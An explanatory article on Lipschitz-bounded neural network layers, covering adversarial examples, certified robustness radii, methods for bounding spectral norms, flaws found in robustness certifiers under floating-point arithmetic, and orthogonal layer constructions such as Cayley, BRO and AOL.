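# Lipschitz-bounded and distance-preserving neural layers, and how Wasserstein distances track perturbations

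## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how perturbations grow through layers

A Lipschitz-bounded neural network's output never changes by more than a known multiple of the change in its input. Researchers build such networks because changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can change the label an ordinary network assigns to it. If the multiple is small, a short calculation shows how large an alteration must be before the label can change.

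### Layers, logits and adversarial examples

In its simplest form, a neural network is a chain of layers. The input is a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a vector b, and applies a simple function, called the activation, to each number in the result, Wx + b. The common activation ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

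In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for an input with a small, deliberate change that flips a correct answer to a wrong one. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, they altered a set of correctly classified pictures so that the network labelled them all "ostrich".

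These adversarial changes are very different from random noise. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 per pixel made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, so testing a network on noisy inputs reveals little about its worst case.

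### The Lipschitz constant, global and local

The worst case has a standard measure. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define it, is the smallest number L such that for every pair of inputs x and y

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the left-hand side is the distance between the outputs and the right-hand side is L times the distance between the inputs. If L is 3, two inputs that lie 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. Most pairs may stay far below that limit. A function with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, and its outputs are never farther apart than its inputs.

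The Lipschitz constant depends on the choice of distance. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences, unless stated otherwise. This choice also limits what a guarantee can cover. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels barely changes how it looks, but it can change so many pixel values that the Euclidean distance is too large for a guarantee about small changes to apply.

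The definition above is global because it covers every pair of inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses the local version, which requires the same inequality only for inputs inside a given region, such as a small ball around one image. A local constant can never exceed the global one and is often far smaller. For the function that squares a number, the constant is 2 between −1 and 1 and 20 between −10 and 10, but there is no finite constant over the whole number line because the slope keeps growing. For smooth functions, the constant is the steepest slope in the region. With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, replaces the slope, and its steepness is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

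### Why a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm

For the linear part of a layer the calculation is exact. Feed in x and y and subtract the results:

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y).

The vector b cancels, so only W's effect on the length of a vector matters. Every matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. Only the stretch changes lengths. Its factors are the matrix's singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. No vector grows by more than this factor and at least one grows by exactly this factor, so the spectral norm is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's linear part. The same holds for convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across an image, because that operation is also linear.

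The matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second. A change of 0.01 in the first coordinate becomes 0.02, and the same change in the second becomes 0.005. The matrix's spectral norm is 2.

Activation functions add little to the growth of a perturbation. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of other common activations: 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, which therefore stretches some distances slightly.

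### The product bound

The constants of single layers combine by applying the definition twice. Suppose the first layer f₁ has constant L₁ and the second layer f₂ has constant L₂. The inputs to the second layer are f₁(x) and f₁(y), so

‖f₂(f₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(y))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f₁(x) − f₁(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product is called the product bound. With ReLU activations, it equals the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms.

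If five layers in sequence each have a Lipschitz constant of 2, an input change of 0.01 can grow to 0.02 after the first layer, then to 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and finally 0.32, which is 32 times the original change. Ten such layers would allow a factor of 1,024. *Parseval Networks* (2017), an early proposal for keeping layer constants near 1, notes that a network's constant can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer has constant 1, an input change of 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01, regardless of depth.

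Szegedy and colleagues derived this bound in the paper that named adversarial examples, and they computed the factors for AlexNet. The upper bounds for its eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Scaman and Virmaux later got 36 million for the same architecture with different weights. Bounds this large are consistent with the fragility, but Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large upper bound doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out.

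### How loose the bound can be

If the layer diag(2, 0.5) feeds into the layer diag(0.5, 2) with no activation in between, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 4, because each layer has spectral norm 2. But the second layer is the inverse of the first, so together they return every input unchanged, and the true constant is 1.

The product bound is too large because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most comes out exactly aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux argue that these directions tend to be misaligned in trained networks. They calculate that in an idealised case, where the directions are random and each wide layer stretches essentially only one of them, the bound is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. For five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the factor is roughly 100.

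Their measurements show the same growth with depth. They trained small networks on two-dimensional data, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that for ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they could find on a sample of ImageNet photographs.

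Khromov and Singh make a good case that the lower of the two numbers is closer to the truth, at least near real data. Using the smaller ResNet18, they blended the 1,000 images where the network's slope was steepest, looking for steeper places between them, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. But a search like this can always miss a steep spot, so a guarantee needs an upper bound.

Tighter upper bounds exist, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Their refinement, which accounts for the alignment of neighbouring layers, cut the ten-layer bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still more than 100 times what the grid search found. Xu and Sivaranjani get much closer by bounding the constant only in a region around one input. When that region is a small enough ball, their upper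 bound is close to the exact slope at its centre, but it holds only within the ball.

A sharper estimate also does not make the network less sensitive. In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that ordinary training does not push the boundary between classes away from the inputs, so even a perfect estimate may guarantee robustness only to tiny perturbations. This is the main argument for building networks whose layers have small Lipschitz constants from the start.

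### Empirical and certified robustness

A network is robust at an input if no change below a stated size alters its answer. Researchers support this claim with either tests or proofs. Empirical robustness means that no known attack succeeds, which researchers test by running the strongest attacks they have on a set of inputs and counting the answers that stay the same. Certified robustness means there is a proof that no attack below the stated size can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

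Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network empirically robust. For each training input, it searches a small surrounding ball for the most damaging change, then trains the network on the altered input. The search is only approximate, so the real worst case may be worse than any change used in training. Other defences filter inputs or try to detect suspicious ones. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a new defence withstands existing attacks but later fails against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

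Several methods can prove robustness. Formal verification expresses the network and the permitted changes as constraints for a solver, but exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but it needs many runs and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run, whose logits give a certified radius, a distance within which the answer provably can't change.

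A network may resist every attack tried on it even if there is no way to prove that it always will. For a linear classifier, a proof is always available because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary between classes, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate guarantees that nearby inputs get the same label, even if that label is wrong.

### Calibration and how to measure it

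Many uses of a classifier depend on its confidence as well as its answer, and a Lipschitz constant limits how fast that confidence can change from one input to the next. Luo and colleagues calculate that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, so if the logits move by at most 0.32, the vector of probabilities moves by at most 0.16. This bound does not establish that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence is justified.

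A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example that, of all the inputs to which a model assigns some label with probability 0.3, about 30% should have that label. In practice, most studies check only the class the model rates most likely.

The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main measure. The recipe sorts predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin it takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

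ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. Here is an example with 100 predictions:

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. The classifier is overconfident in the upper two rows and slightly underconfident in the last. These gaps can't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute values. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, explains that without the weights, a bin with a handful of predictions would count as much as a bin with thousands.

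*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition of ECE doesn't specify how to draw the bins or treat multiple classes, so two studies can report different figures for the same model. A low ECE also doesn't mean a classifier is useful. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer with 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

### From single inputs to distributions

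A layer's Lipschitz constant limits how far apart it can move two inputs, but doesn't stop it from moving them closer together. A layer that sends every input to the same point has constant 0, and later layers can't tell the inputs apart. Distance-preserving layers therefore add a lower bound, so that the distance between two outputs is at least a stated fraction of the distance between their inputs. The Lipschitz bound also applies to whole collections of inputs, such as the photographs from one camera and those from its replacement. The Wasserstein distance between two collections is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one into the other, and a layer multiplies it by at most its Lipschitz constant.

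## How a known Lipschitz constant guarantees a prediction

A classifier changes its answer only when another class's logit overtakes the top one. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap between two logits can close as the input moves, so the size of the gap determines how far the input must move before the answer can change.

### The margin certificate

Suppose the logits f(x) have Lipschitz constant L, and let m be the margin at x, the top logit minus the runner-up. Move the input to a new point x′ at distance d. The definition of L gives

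‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · d.

Let a be the change in the top logit and b the change in some rival's logit. Both are entries of the vector f(x′) − f(x), so a² + b² ≤ (L · d)². The gap between the two logits changes by a − b. For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side minus the left is (a + b)², which can't be negative. Taking square roots gives

|a − b| ≤ √2 · L · d.

The gap was at least m at x, so at x′ it is at least m − √2 · L · d. That is positive for every rival as long as

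d < m / (√2 · L),

and the right-hand side is the certified radius. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, use the certificate in this form. If each logit could move by the full L · d, the factor would be 2 and not √2. But the two logits share one budget, and the worst they can do is move L · d/√2 each in opposite directions. The factor depends on the choice of distance. Brau and colleagues give the general formula, in which it rises to 2 if distance means the largest change in any single number.

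With L = 1, a margin of 0.7 gives a radius of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. With L = 32, the product bound for five layers that each have Lipschitz constant 2, the same margin gives a radius of about 0.015. The usual test radii for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The radius for L = 1 is larger than all three, while the radius for L = 32 is about a ninth of the smallest.

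Even the largest of these radii is small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels. A radius of 36/255 allows one number to change by 36 levels, or all of them to change by about 0.65 levels each. At 108/255, all of them can change by just under two levels each.

The margin alone doesn't determine the radius within which the prediction is guaranteed. Doubling the last layer's weights and bias doubles every margin, but it also doubles the Lipschitz constant L, so the radius stays the same.

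The certificate gets stronger if each pair of classes has its own constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) divides each logit gap by that gap's Lipschitz constant and takes the smallest result as the certified radius. An easily computed bound on a pair's constant is the product bound for all layers except the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If those rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the difference has length 0.63. The general formula would replace this length with √2 times the matrix's spectral norm, a product of 1.90, so using the pair's own constant triples the radius.

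### Certified robust accuracy

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The definition requires correctness because a wrong prediction can also be certified.

Certified wrong answers are common. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certified a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141. The certificate covered 46.1% of the test images but the CRA was 36.0%, so about one image in ten had a certified wrong answer. On HIGGS, a two-class particle-physics task, the network was right on 71.9% of inputs and had certificates for 82.9%. The CRA was 62.7%, so about a fifth of inputs had certified wrong answers.

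CRA is also only a lower bound on the true share of correct and robust answers, because an input without a certificate may still be robust. On the CIFAR-10 network, attacks changed the answer for at least 33.4% of the test images. That leaves 20.5% with neither a certificate nor a successful attack, and Murray takes this as a sign that the network's Lipschitz bound is loose. The gap is far wider for networks that, unlike this one, were not trained to have a small bound.

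### Why an ordinary network gets almost nothing

The certificate is valid for any upper bound on L, including the product bound. Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 36 million for AlexNet. With that bound, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require the top logit to exceed every other logit by about 7 million. A margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.0000002.

The exact constant would help, but it is NP-hard to compute. In a ReLU network, every neuron is on or off, and for each pattern of on and off neurons the network acts as a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of these matrices, counting only patterns that some input can produce. A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux showed that finding the pattern with the largest norm is as hard as maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a known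 NP-hard problem.

For small networks, a search that discards most patterns early can still finish. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports an exact constant of 4.23 after six minutes for a network trained on bike-sharing data.

### Tighter upper bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU never stretches a distance. But ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, which is a stronger condition. If a neuron's input changes by u and its output by p, then p lies between 0 and u, so

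p(u − p) ≥ 0.

LipSDP, the method from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), applies this inequality to every neuron and scales each resulting inequality by a non-negative multiplier. It then searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable bound on the change in the network's output. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix to have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign.

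A network with two neurons shows the gain. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a first layer with weights 1 and −1 and a second with weights 1 and 1 compute the absolute value. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. Let the input change by d and the two neurons' outputs by p and q. The slope condition gives p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0. With a weight of 2 on each,

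(p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q) = d² − (d − p + q)².

The two added terms on the left are never negative, and the right side is at most d². So the output change p + q is at most d in size, which proves the exact constant of 1.

LipSDP takes a lot of computation because its matrix has rows for every neuron in the network and so grows with depth. The 2019 paper offered three versions that trade accuracy for speed, and for deep networks it split the layers into blocks of five and multiplied the blocks' bounds. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues broke the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy, in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A later method, ECLipsE, processes the layers one at a time, and its memory use doesn't grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network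 Feedback Systems* (2026). Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound.

The most accurate of the three original versions also has a worse problem: it can return a bound below the true constant, as it did in the *ExLipBaB* experiments. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids known counterexamples to this version by using a separate weight for each neuron, as in the calculation above, and no terms that link different neurons.

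Fazlyab and colleagues found a cheaper compromise, LipLT. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU,

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

In a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the linear halves combine into the single matrix W₂W₁, and the bound becomes

½ · ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖,

where the bars around a matrix stand for its spectral norm. This never exceeds the product bound, and it is smaller when the two layers' strongest directions don't line up. In the absolute-value network W₂W₁ is 0, so LipLT also gives 1. It is less accurate than LipSDP in general but handles much larger networks.

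### Bounds that hold only near one input

The Lipschitz bound only has to hold between x and the altered inputs the certificate covers, so a local constant is enough. For the bike-sharing network, restricting every input coordinate to between −0.2 and 0.2 lowers the exact constant from 4.23 to 3.61 and cuts the time to compute it from six minutes to 40 seconds.

But the certificate can't extend past the region where the constant is valid. If L = 2 holds within 0.2 of an image and the margin is 0.7, the formula gives a radius of 0.25, but the prediction is guaranteed only within 0.2. A larger region would allow a larger radius, but it may also contain steeper places, which would raise L. The other drawback is that a local constant has to be computed for every input, while a global constant is computed once per network. After that, each certificate takes little more computation than running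 the network.

### Estimating the spectral norm from below and from above

Every certificate so far assumes that the number used for L is an upper bound. The layers' spectral norms usually come from an iterative approximation, and the most common one, power iteration, can underestimate them, so the computed L may be too small for the certificate to hold.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, and rescales it. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current v. M cannot stretch any vector by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops early, L comes out too small and the certified radius too large.

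Gram iteration bounds a matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, by repeatedly replacing the matrix M with MᵀM. Each replacement squares every singular value, so after a few repetitions the largest is far greater than the rest. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. It is therefore never below the spectral norm, and for the new matrix the two are almost equal. Taking the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm once for each replacement gives a bound for the original. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proved that the result is an upper bound at every step.

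The matrix diag(2, 1.9), whose spectral norm is 2, is a hard case for power iteration because its two singular values are close. Starting from the vector (0.1, 1), the estimates are:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.901 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 1.901 | 2.321 |
| 3 | 1.902 | 2.046 |
| 5 | 1.903 | 2.001 |

The product bound compounds the 5% error in each layer's estimate. Across ten such layers, using the estimates from five steps of power iteration would make the certified radius about 1.6 times too large.

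In Delattre and colleagues' experiments, Gram iteration reached the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. Convolutional layers have very large matrices, so they use a Fourier transform to split the matrix into many small blocks and take the largest bound. The split is exact only if the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, but most networks pad the edges with a constant instead.

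### A formally verified certifier and the errors it exposed

A correct method can still fail because of a programming error. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler accepts a program only if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets its specification. Their specification was the robustness guarantee. In the process, they found three faults in the code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released with GloRo, their method for training robust networks.

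The most serious fault was in the power iteration, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero when rescaling it. In a layer with very small weights, the vector could be shorter than 10⁻⁹, so each rescaling shrank it and lowered the estimate.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary network for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. With ReLU these changes cancel, so the network's answers and true sensitivity stayed essentially the same, but the code's estimate of its Lipschitz constant fell sharply. At a radius of 1.58, the code reported a CRA of 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, out of 10,000 test images.

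The code also mishandled ties. If all logits were equal, it certified the answer at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. Someone with access to the weights could search for an input that produces all-zero logits and get a certificate for it. Finally, with extremely small weights, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant 0, and the code certified every input at every radius.

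These faults matter most when someone wants to deceive the certifier, for example by publishing a model with a false claim of robustness. On an untampered MNIST network trained with GloRo, the old code certified 95.76% of test images at radius 0.3, and the verified code certified 95.74%. Tobler and colleagues consider the old code good enough for training but not for certifying the answers of a safety-critical system.

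The verified certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions and rounds every square root up, which made bounding the layers slow. This step took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without the added vectors b, and its proof assumes that the network computes without rounding.

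### What floating-point arithmetic adds

Real networks round their results because they usually store numbers in a floating-point format such as float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit the rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside a certified radius. Their attacks succeeded in up to 15% of cases on a neural network and in over half on random linear classifiers. To prevent this, they propose computing with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value.

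Intervals can make the certifier's own arithmetic safe, but they don't address rounding in the network. Murray points out that a network in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because two nearly identical inputs can round to outputs that lie a fixed step apart. He tested the verified certifier and found that these errors can produce false certificates despite the looseness of the Lipschitz bound. He found such certificates for all three networks he tried, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, his search found none for ordinary test images.

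That changed when Murray tampered with the weights. He added a million to every output of the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but in float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the steps add large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. When he made the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

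His remedy is to subtract a rounding allowance E from the margin. With K for the constant of the gap between two logits, the network's answer is certified at radius ε only if, for every rival class,

gap − K · ε − E > 0.

E bounds the sum of the rounding error at the original input and the largest rounding error at any input within ε of it. Murray also moved the Gram iteration from exact fractions to float64, a format with about 16 digits, and added a proven bound on its rounding error. This cut the preparation time for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

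The allowance lowers the CRA only slightly on most of his networks. On MNIST, the CRA fell from 95.4% to 95.2%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, because rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, which for these images is about 200 times the radius being certified. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors against a float64 run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. In float16, which has only about three digits of precision, the method could not certify any input on any of the networks.

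## How layers are built to have a bounded Lipschitz constant

A certificate divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant, so most designs aim to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which keeps the product bound at most 1. Designers impose this condition through the training loss, a formula for the weights, the layout of a whole layer, or the optimiser.

### A penalty in the training loss

*Parseval Networks* works through the loss. For each weight matrix W, the method adds the penalty

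(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only if WᵀW = I. In that case

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²,

so W keeps every length and has spectral norm 1.

Driving the penalty to zero after every training step would take too long, and it could move the weights far from where the training step had put them. The method therefore takes a single step down the penalty each time:

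W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ of W to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.01, a singular value of 1.1 becomes 1.098, and the next training step may increase it again. The weights stay close to the constraint without satisfying it exactly, so a certificate for such a network has to use the actual norms of its weight matrices rather than the intended value of 1.

Scaling every row of W to length 1 would be simpler, but it limits the spectral norm to 1 only if the rows are also perpendicular. For example, if both rows of a 2×2 matrix are (1, 0), the matrix maps the vector (1, 0) to (1, 1), stretching it by a factor of √2.

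Many networks also add a layer's input x to its output g(x), which is called a skip connection. If g is 1-Lipschitz, the sum x + g(x) can have a Lipschitz constant as high as 2. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are learned, non-negative and add up to 1, so the constant is at most 1.

### Dividing by the spectral norm

A stricter approach builds the constraint into the weights. Training adjusts unconstrained parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns them into a matrix that satisfies the constraint for every θ, so the optimiser works without changes. For a fully connected layer, the program can compute the matrix once after training and store it, so the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

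The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix W by its spectral norm ‖W‖. This norm is usually estimated by power iteration, which can underestimate it and leave the normalised matrix with a norm slightly above 1. The larger problem is that the normalised matrix preserves length only along the direction that W stretches most. For example, singular values of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1, 0.25 and 0.05.

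The layers diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) from the earlier example together return every input unchanged. Spectral normalisation turns them into diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). The product bound is now 1, but the two layers together shrink every vector to a quarter of its length. A certificate based on the product bound therefore gives a quarter of the radius that the true constant would allow.

Training also suffers, because gradients pass backwards through the same matrices and a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase a gradient's length. If each layer multiplies that length by 0.25, about a millionth of it remains after ten layers. The network ends up far less steep than its constraint permits. Li and colleagues call this shrinking of the gradient "gradient norm attenuation", and note that under spectral normalisation of convolutions the smaller singular values tend to vanish during training.

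### Formulas for orthogonal matrices

All singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so multiplying by it preserves the length of every vector. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of linear layers with orthogonal weights has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product bound. Activations between the layers can still shorten vectors, as ReLU does when it sets negative entries to zero.

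Layers with different numbers of inputs and outputs use semi-orthogonal matrices, because an orthogonal matrix must be square. Luo and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, W can satisfy WᵀW = I, which preserves all distances. If it has fewer outputs, it must map some directions to zero, and the condition WWᵀ = I preserves lengths in the remaining directions.

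Several formulas produce orthogonal matrices. The Björck iteration starts with a matrix of spectral norm at most 1 and repeats

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

The Björck iteration maps each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A value of 0.25 rises to 0.367, 0.526, 0.716, 0.891, 0.983 and 0.9996 over six steps. Brau and colleagues point out that this is gradient descent on the Parseval penalty with a large step size. Parseval training takes one small step per update, while the Björck iteration continues until the constraint almost holds.

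The Cayley transform needs no iteration. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which means that Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix θ supplies one through A = θ − θᵀ. The transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Here is a 2×2 example that starts from arbitrary numbers:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| θ | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| A = θ − θᵀ | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |
| I − A | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
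| (I + A)⁻¹ | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Q | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It sends (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5. The transform works for every skew-symmetric A because I − A and I + A can trade places in a product:

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I.

The matrix exponential also turns A into an orthogonal matrix:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

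If A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For example, if A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t. A computer has to cut off the series for exp(A) after finitely many terms, which can change the lengths of vectors. For t = 1, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that multiplies the length of every vector by about 1.12. With two more terms, the factor is about 0.994.

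A newer formula comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Their block reflector (BRO) uses a matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W is a reflection that reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The formula is exact, and the only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which is small if V has few columns. V must not be square, because then W would always be −I.

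A single BRO layer can produce only symmetric orthogonal matrices, so it can't produce the rotation Q above. Two reflections in a row do make a rotation, so a deep network can partly make up for this limitation. Lai and colleagues found networks of BRO layers competitive with those using other orthogonal layers.

They also tested LOT, which computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) with Newton's method. Starting from a common random initialisation, LOT returned layers that weren't orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The exact formula gives an orthogonal matrix, but the computed matrix may not be orthogonal if Newton's method hasn't converged.

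### AOL, a cheaper rescaling

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers (AOL) avoid both iteration and inversion. They take a free matrix P, compute M = PᵀP, and multiply column i of P by

dᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|).

The sum is the squared length of column i plus its overlap with the other columns. If P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), M has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The sums are 2 and 3, so AOL divides the columns of P by √2 and √3. The result has singular values 1 and 0.41, whereas spectral normalisation would give 1 and 0.38.

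The bound follows from the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b². For any vector v, the squared length of the layer's linear output is

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ dᵢvᵢ dⱼvⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| · ½(dᵢ²vᵢ² + dⱼ²vⱼ²) = Σᵢ dᵢ²vᵢ² Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| = Σᵢ vᵢ².

The rescaled matrix therefore never lengthens a vector. If the columns of P are perpendicular, their overlaps are zero and the rescaled columns have length 1, so a square P becomes orthogonal after rescaling. Otherwise, the rescaled matrix shrinks some directions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers need not start out orthogonal but are close to orthogonal by the end of training.

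### Layers with the activation inside

Some designs bound a whole layer, activation included, without bounding each part separately. The convex potential layer (CPL) has a skip connection and computes

l(x) = x − (2/s²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where s is the spectral norm of W and σ is an activation such as ReLU, whose slope lies between 0 and 1.

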